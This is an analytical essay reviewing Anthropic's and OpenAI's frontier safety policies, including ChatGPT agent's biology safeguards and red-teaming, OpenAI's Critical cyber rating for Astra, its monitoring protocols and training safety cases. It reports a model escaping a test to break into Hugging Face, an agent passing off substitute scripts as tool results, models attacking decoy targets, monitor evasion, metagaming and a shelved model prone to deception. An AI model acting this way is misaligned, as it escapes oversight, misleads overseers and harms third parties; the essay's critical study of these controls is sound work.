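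In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to be an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the disagreement. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public wording gave readers little indication that the figure was so close to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded after reading the November assessment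 that it had been crossed by then.

The benchmark data give a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear from them whether progress has doubled. Anthropic abandoned its old rules partly because capability thresholds were ambiguous, and the most important threshold under the new rules is ambiguous too.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic disclosed its decision in the documents for its stock market listing, successive versions of which Zinner compared. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

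The policy reasonably allows this, since benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, and a developer that waits for proof will act late. But an expectation is harder for others to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not discuss some material, including forecasts of future models' results.

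The decision also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's next report needs outside review. In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy requires outside review of reports that cover a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it only through models it has yet to build, the next report may not strictly require a review. The August report came out mid-month, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

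Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause either, unless one of the two conditions about competitors applies. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it would have required Anthropic to put the corresponding safeguards in place once a model crossed it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic describes its old commitment as a promise to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3 was therefore a retreat, even if the policy is called a "living document". Such a promise is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. Less than nine months later, the company announced that it had met the automated research threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute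 and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and gave its reasons before the rule would have forced it to stop. METR's original 2023 proposal included a similar exception for developers with less careful rivals. If Anthropic had kept a rule it could not follow, it might also have gradually weakened the rule's meaning, much as it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in 2025.

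The claim that the new system is more candid has some support. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because the August one revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But METR found that the February report's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that the August report understated the acceleration. The public knows about these faults because Anthropic voluntarily gave METR private material. It had not declared any model highly capable, which would have made outside review compulsory. A company under more commercial pressure could decide to share less.

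The greater loss is that Anthropic no longer has to strengthen its protections when it is in doubt. If it cannot rule out that AI is dramatically speeding up its research, it has to explain its reasoning in a report, and its executives then decide what to do. This matters less for known biological weapons, because the ASL-3 protections remain in place. But Anthropic has met the threshold for automated research without committing to the level of security it recommends to the rest of the industry.

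## OpenAI's biology threshold and ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy requires safeguards before release, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had made a similar choice about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier because its policy required stronger protections in cases of doubt. OpenAI's policy had no such rule and left the decision to expert judgement.

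That policy was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI still relied on the framework in September 2026, when the company rated its Astra model Critical for cyber ability in *Path to Astra*. By then the company was revising the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Which risks OpenAI tracks

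OpenAI routinely tests its frontier models for a short list of dangers that it calls tracked categories. A danger must meet five criteria to get onto the list:

- There is a plausible route from the AI ability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
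- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier of research categories, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Sandbagging is also in the lower tier. OpenAI develops tests for the research categories but does not promise to run them at each release.

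Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. This is a gap, because a danger that nobody can measure yet may still be serious. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy with a catalogue of 24 types of AI risk and found that it prioritized tests for parts of only three. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the catalogue includes risks such as toxic content and inequality, which a policy on mass-casualty harm was not written to address.

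### High and Critical in biology

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help relative to a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, the 2021 baseline stays fixed as models improve.

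A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. Or it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI would have to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. For a model at the High threshold, OpenAI needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before an external release.

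The High threshold does not specify what share of novices the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the share could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, that range runs from one success to 10,000.

### Cheap tests first, then deep dives

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, as proxies for the dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI wanted tests it could run often because its releases had become more frequent, as advances in reasoning let it improve models without a major new training run.

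Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. Deep dives include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations. They also show whether the automated tests measure what they are meant to measure.

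Unlike an indicative threshold, Google DeepMind's alert threshold is deliberately set below the dangerous level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for having no safety buffer. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it does not say how much to add to the result. For early warning, it instead relies on tests during training and a commitment to begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

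If a model is rated High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways harm could happen, match each to a protection, and describe how well the protections work and what risk remains. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. It also considers the risk from comparable models elsewhere. A clause about competitors allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements.

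The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the advisory group, and can act without it. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the policy lets the chief executive override every safety recommendation. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but this check works only if the board chooses to intervene.

### The June warning

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it said that its current models, including the reasoning model o3, were below the threshold, but that it had already added early versions of the planned safeguards to many of them. This gave staff practice running the filters and reviewing suspicious conversations.

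Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach High. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he was more worried about novices copying known threats than about entirely new ones. He also said that stopping 99% of harmful uses would not be enough and the safeguards needed "near perfection".

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 29 days later. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Outsiders had about a month's notice, but OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for more than a year.

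### What the tests found

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same model family as o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports little or no improvement over earlier models in most of its biology results. OpenAI ran its main automated tests on a version of the agent trained not to refuse.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average person: 40% | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models |
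| 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | OpenAI's best score, but below both |
| Questions on practical know-how | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Between the two |
| 10 hard questions that need a thorough literature search | o3: 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average person on the virology questions, so that test could no longer distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one. With web access, a model can also score well by finding answers online that it could not work out itself. OpenAI gave no indicative thresholds for these tests in the system card, so readers cannot tell which results, if any, triggered an alert.

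The last row comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group that tested the model for OpenAI. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. The agent also gave more accurate citations to obscure papers and could handle several parts of a complex request together. SecureBio thought this would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent was much less reliable with specialist software. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

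Some of SecureBio's evidence was limited because it tried only a handful of questions from some benchmarks. During two of those tests, the agent apparently changed and began answering after only a few seconds of reasoning. The agent scored below o3, probably more because of this change than because of the model's ability.

Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity then spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It answered knowledge and troubleshooting questions about as well as a specialist but was weaker at carrying out tasks. The experts expected graduate students with laboratory experience to benefit most. Novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. Other experts, from the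 company Signature Science, looked for signs of Critical ability and found that the model gave no significant help with designing new threats.

### Acting without proof

None of this showed that the model could enable a novice to make a working weapon. OpenAI based its decision on the trend across models. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that a series of minor steps could together take a model over the threshold.

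The argument addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before. If every new model is just slightly better, a developer could clear all of them and never notice that the last was far more dangerous than the first. But the same argument casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to keep o3 below High, since o3 scored about as well as ChatGPT agent on many of the tests. The small gain in ability does not fully explain why OpenAI classified the two models differently. Having the safeguards ready by July may have made the decision easier.

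Proving that a model is High would probably take a long laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues. By treating the model as High, OpenAI could reuse the safeguards and release the model without waiting for such a trial. OpenAI later made the same precautionary decision about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

OpenAI tuned its filters to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that they would block some safe requests from legitimate users. It also has to run the filters on all of the agent's traffic and pay experts to review suspicious accounts. To reduce the burden on researchers, it planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version. In 2026, it began sponsoring access to its GPT-Rosalind model for trusted developers working on biological defence.

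The precautionary rating also didn't establish whether ChatGPT agent could give a novice meaningful help, and nobody outside OpenAI found out. But a mistaken release could contribute to mass deaths, which is far worse than inconveniencing biologists with unnecessary filters that can be relaxed later. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the precautionary rating as an example for other developers.

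### The safeguards and how they performed

OpenAI's threat model covered novices making known biological threats and, as an extra concern, experts getting direct help with them. Like Anthropic, it expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Before release, it put these protections in place:

- It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could also serve an attacker.
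- A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether each response is safe to show.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for dangerous users, whom OpenAI can ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police.
- A rapid-response team patches newly discovered jailbreaks, and a bounty programme pays outsiders to find them.
- Security controls protect the weights, though OpenAI published no test results for these.

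On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the trained model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the smaller o4-mini. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in a sample resembling normal use. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard set of examples, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless.

As a rough illustration, suppose these rates applied to the same requests and the layers failed independently. The model would give an unsafe answer to 12.1% of requests, the two filters together would catch about 80% of those answers (0.96 × 0.838), and about 2.4% of requests would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. That is far from near perfection, but the test is harsh, since the prompts came from specialists trying to break the model and a real attacker would need many answers without being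 banned. However, the layers may not fail independently, because a jailbreak that works on the model might also work on the filters.

Red-teamers also attacked the whole system. Sixteen people with biosafety-related PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI patched these or decided after review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. It judged the system more resistant than comparable models but warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

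The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given the institute an advantage over real attackers by letting it see the monitor's reasoning and the text of the content policy. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to send the updated system back for more testing. As with Anthropic's tests, these results do not show how hard it would be to find a new attack.

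OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biology. They had an hour to answer questions about producing a dangerous biological agent, once with ordinary resources such as search engines and once with those resources plus ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on.

| Topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
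| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the results give good reason to doubt that there was an effect that large. They do not rule out a smaller benefit, particularly for abrin. They also do not show what novices could have done with an unguarded model, which is what the High threshold concerns.

### When the risk is low enough

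OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that version 2 has stronger requirements for what this means in practice. The policy gives examples of suitable safeguards and tests but sets no maximum risk or required level of confidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the phrase could therefore apply to any dangerous ability and commits the company to very little.

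For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk sufficiently minimized because finding one would be hard, it might ban users who tried, and its staff expected to spot and fix any that became public. These reasons are sensible, but the last does not cover an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. OpenAI would then depend on its monitoring to catch the misuse.

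OpenAI argues for using expert judgement because test scores are only proxies. Its assessments depend on assumptions about how people make biological weapons, and it can hardly test those assumptions directly. Experts can also discount a flawed test or notice a trend that no single score reveals. OpenAI added in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that new abilities emerge in complex ways, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

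The ChatGPT agent case supports this argument, since a rule based only on a large improvement over o3 would probably have cleared the model. But the same freedom would have allowed the advisory group to wait for definitive evidence and release the model without the High safeguards. OpenAI could be more specific and still leave room for judgement. Its policy already directs staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, and if OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could see which results would delay a release.

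## OpenAI's Astra, the first Critical rating and safety cases for training

OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High. In September 2026, it gave a model called Astra its first Critical rating because of what Astra could do in a cyber attack. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development too.

### High and Critical in cybersecurity

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

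- Without human intervention, it can find flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

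A model rated High makes human attackers more productive, but one rated Critical may be able to carry out attacks with little human help. A Critical model could therefore do damage during training or testing, before anyone outside the company has access.

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could be High, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), and was setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3 Codex, a February 2026 coding model. In March it extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for that level, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. For GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, it added activation classifiers, which detect signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical.

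In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident raised the question of whether OpenAI already had a Critical model. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework suggested that it did. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report after a review.

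### Four weeks from doubt to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. As with ChatGPT agent, it acted without waiting to resolve the doubt. It isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began automated monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

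Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

The pause was only partial. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any in advance, so it worked out the standard while deciding which work could continue. Continuing some work did not clearly break the rule, because OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic's policy for Claude Opus 4 was to treat unresolved doubt as though the model had crossed the threshold, which would have left less room for interpretation.

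On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed larger stoppages. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many smaller jobs could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure environments.

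Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week halt as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. It is unclear how much the Critical threshold contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had stopped some research immediately after that incident, before it announced any doubts about Astra. On 1 September, it described the pause as a response to the incident, meant to harden its training systems. If the break-in was the main cause, OpenAI learned of the danger more from an accident than from its evaluations.

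OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system in which activation classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces. The classifiers pass suspicious activity to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

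Up to an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, which is a long time if the model can break into computers by itself. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models need to run. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

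On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra and said that the new requirements were in place. On 1 September, four days after the run resumed, it confirmed that the existing Astra was Critical and published its full account of what the safeguards had to achieve. It began releasing the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users and developers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The time from public doubt to release was 27 days.

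### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. A perfect score does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the benchmark, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data included material from it. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 more recently published high-severity flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

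Even a perfect score on these tests would not qualify a model as Critical, because the definition concerns flaws that nobody knows about yet. In the second test, however, Astra discovered two new flaws while working on the 20 known ones, and used them in an exploit. OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them to escape the sandbox, which is meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on all this evidence.

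The published evidence does not quite match the definition. The first condition refers to *many* critical systems, but OpenAI described expert tests of only one browser and one operating system. It also summarized the ability as working "without a person guiding each step", which is less demanding than working without human intervention because it would allow a person to help at two or three points. The 1 September announcement included no separate test of the second condition, a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish.

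These gaps would matter more if OpenAI had used them to argue for a lower rating. Instead, it made the cautious choice and rated the model Critical on evidence that a stricter reader might have found incomplete. But OpenAI again relied on judgement and published no score that marks the boundary, so outsiders cannot predict from Astra's case how it will rate the next model.

### Two routes to harm

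OpenAI's safeguards had to cover two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Attackers could use it, or it could take harmful actions nobody had authorized. The second danger also exists inside the company, so some protections had to be in place during development.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers on its conversations, and looked for abuse afterwards to disrupt attackers. It applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and began tracking those users across conversations, because an attacker can split a harmful project into pieces that look innocent. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities, and planned to extend that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It had tested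 Astra's exploit-writing ability with this fuller access, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user can get.

In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold reduction. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

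1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59, or 59%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next, and the test set may be harder or easier than what attackers try. Still, the calculation shows why refusals alone are not enough. Much depends on whether the classifiers stop the answers the model doesn't refuse and how quickly OpenAI bans people who keep trying, but the announcement included no comparable figures for either.

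The main evidence on unauthorized actions came from two tests of whether Astra would respect limits. In the first, an automated reviewer blocked an action Astra was attempting. Astra could then stop, look for a safer way, retry a similar command or exploit a weakness in the setup to get around the reviewer. It never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

OpenAI designed the second test with the Hugging Face incident in mind. It gave the models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack them instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Two days later, in its release announcement, OpenAI again reported zero for Astra but gave 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same evaluation,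 without explaining the difference.

As a second line of defence, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorized. The company warned customers that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

### Why OpenAI considered the risk low enough

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that Astra's did, because the model refused more harmful requests than its predecessor, stayed within its limits in tests, and had further layers of protection around it. OpenAI also said that, according to retrospective testing, the safeguards its released products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It said Astra's safeguards were stronger than those.

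That last argument supports the quality of the safeguards. However, OpenAI had protections that would have worked and was not using them on the model that escaped. A safety argument for development therefore also needs evidence that the safeguards are running wherever the model is.

Like the hypothetical safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning starts with routes to harm and matches protections to each, but it does not go on to use test results to estimate risk. OpenAI did not estimate how many people would try to misuse Astra, how long the safeguards would delay them or how much harm a successful attempt would cause. It also reached its conclusion while a new round of red-teaming was still under way.

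The system card, which OpenAI published with the release on 3 September, shows a substantial decline in how well observers can monitor the model through its chain of thought, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). This weakens the case for the monitors, because a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning will miss more if that reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing. OpenAI's classifiers also look at the model's internal activity and its actions, so the defence does not depend entirely on what the model writes. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as its backup in case alignment failed, and one of the monitor's main sources of information had become less useful.

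OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether Astra could control what appeared in its reasoning and evade a monitor. It also covers metagaming, in which a model works out that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Metagaming could make the decoy test less reliable, because a model that recognized the decoys would have left them alone regardless of how it might act elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception in AI models, ran separate alignment tests.

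Other findings were more favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra also did better when asked, as an agent, to help plan violence or commit fraud. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the card saying it had updated some of the alignment tests, and published Astra's results on the new versions.

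### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines that extend safety cases from releasing a model to training it. Under the guidelines, staff should write a structured safety argument before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and was still introducing the practices internally.

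卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three kinds of protection that the argument must cover.

| Protection | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Review the training data, improve the graders, repair tasks that a model could cheat on, and track metagaming |
| Containment | Secure the sandbox and the systems that host it in several layers, keep red-teaming them, and store tamper-proof records of what agents do |
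| Monitoring | Catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and set a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert |

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. This improves on the August procedure, which expected staff to pause the work themselves, because the run now pauses even if staff are asleep, busy or reluctant to stop an expensive run.

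Once the safety case is ready, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Barrett and colleagues had recommended challengers of this kind.

The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of objecting to an unsafe run, this rule would stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with half the time under a majority vote. The real advantage is smaller because the reviewers work for the same company, see much the same evidence and face the same commercial pressure. Even so, the veto is a stronger check than the one on releases in version 2 of the framework, where the chief executive can override the safety advisers.

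In their performance reviews, leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case and any incidents. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that staff must also be able to trace how they have used a misaligned model's output. If the model wrote training data for other models or graded their work, deleting it would not remove its influence on them.

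After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out what caused the misbehaviour, for instance by removing parts of the training process and checking whether the misbehaviour disappears. Employees can ask to see the original records and samples from the model. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and planned improvements when the investigation ends. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. But the commitment to publish applies to the investigations, so the public may see the reasoning behind a training run only if there is a serious incident.

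Safety engineers would recognize much of this. Feakins and colleagues complained in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases usually start with a finished model. OpenAI's guidelines start earlier, require records and make particular people responsible. But they begin with reinforcement learning, after a developer has chosen the data for initial training. They also leave reviewers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that judgment was the weakest part of the decision on Astra.

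### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

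Most decisions under the framework depend on a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its tendencies. Capabilities usually rise from one model to the next, but alignment can get worse, as it did between Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model, and the version planned for the following month. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, even a closely related one.

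In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for holding the model back, but objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI had published no passing score for its alignment tests, so outsiders could not tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would make the same decision under more commercial pressure. By 17 November, OpenAI had a system card for another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

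### The promised framework

In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the whole framework was out of date. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it wanted an approach that builds on the existing framework and goes beyond it.

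The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework had not appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its publications, includes no new version between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorts its tests by the High and Critical levels. OpenAI did publish a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how the company's practices fit new laws and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

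The company has instead described its new practices in separate announcements. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the half-hour steps in the August procedure, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and give the order.

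Until OpenAI puts these practices in one policy, it is hard to tell which are binding. A company can change a practice it described in an announcement without revising the framework, and outsiders have no single text to check its conduct against.

### Restraint and its critics

OpenAI says the stricter security involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has also argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

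Good evidence suggests that OpenAI showed restraint. It delayed Astra, gave up a planned release and paused training again in late September as reports of misbehaving AI agents accumulated. It also tightened its requirements during these months, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The strongest criticism comes from OpenAI's disclosures about its earlier monitoring. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it thought carried the most risk, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report.

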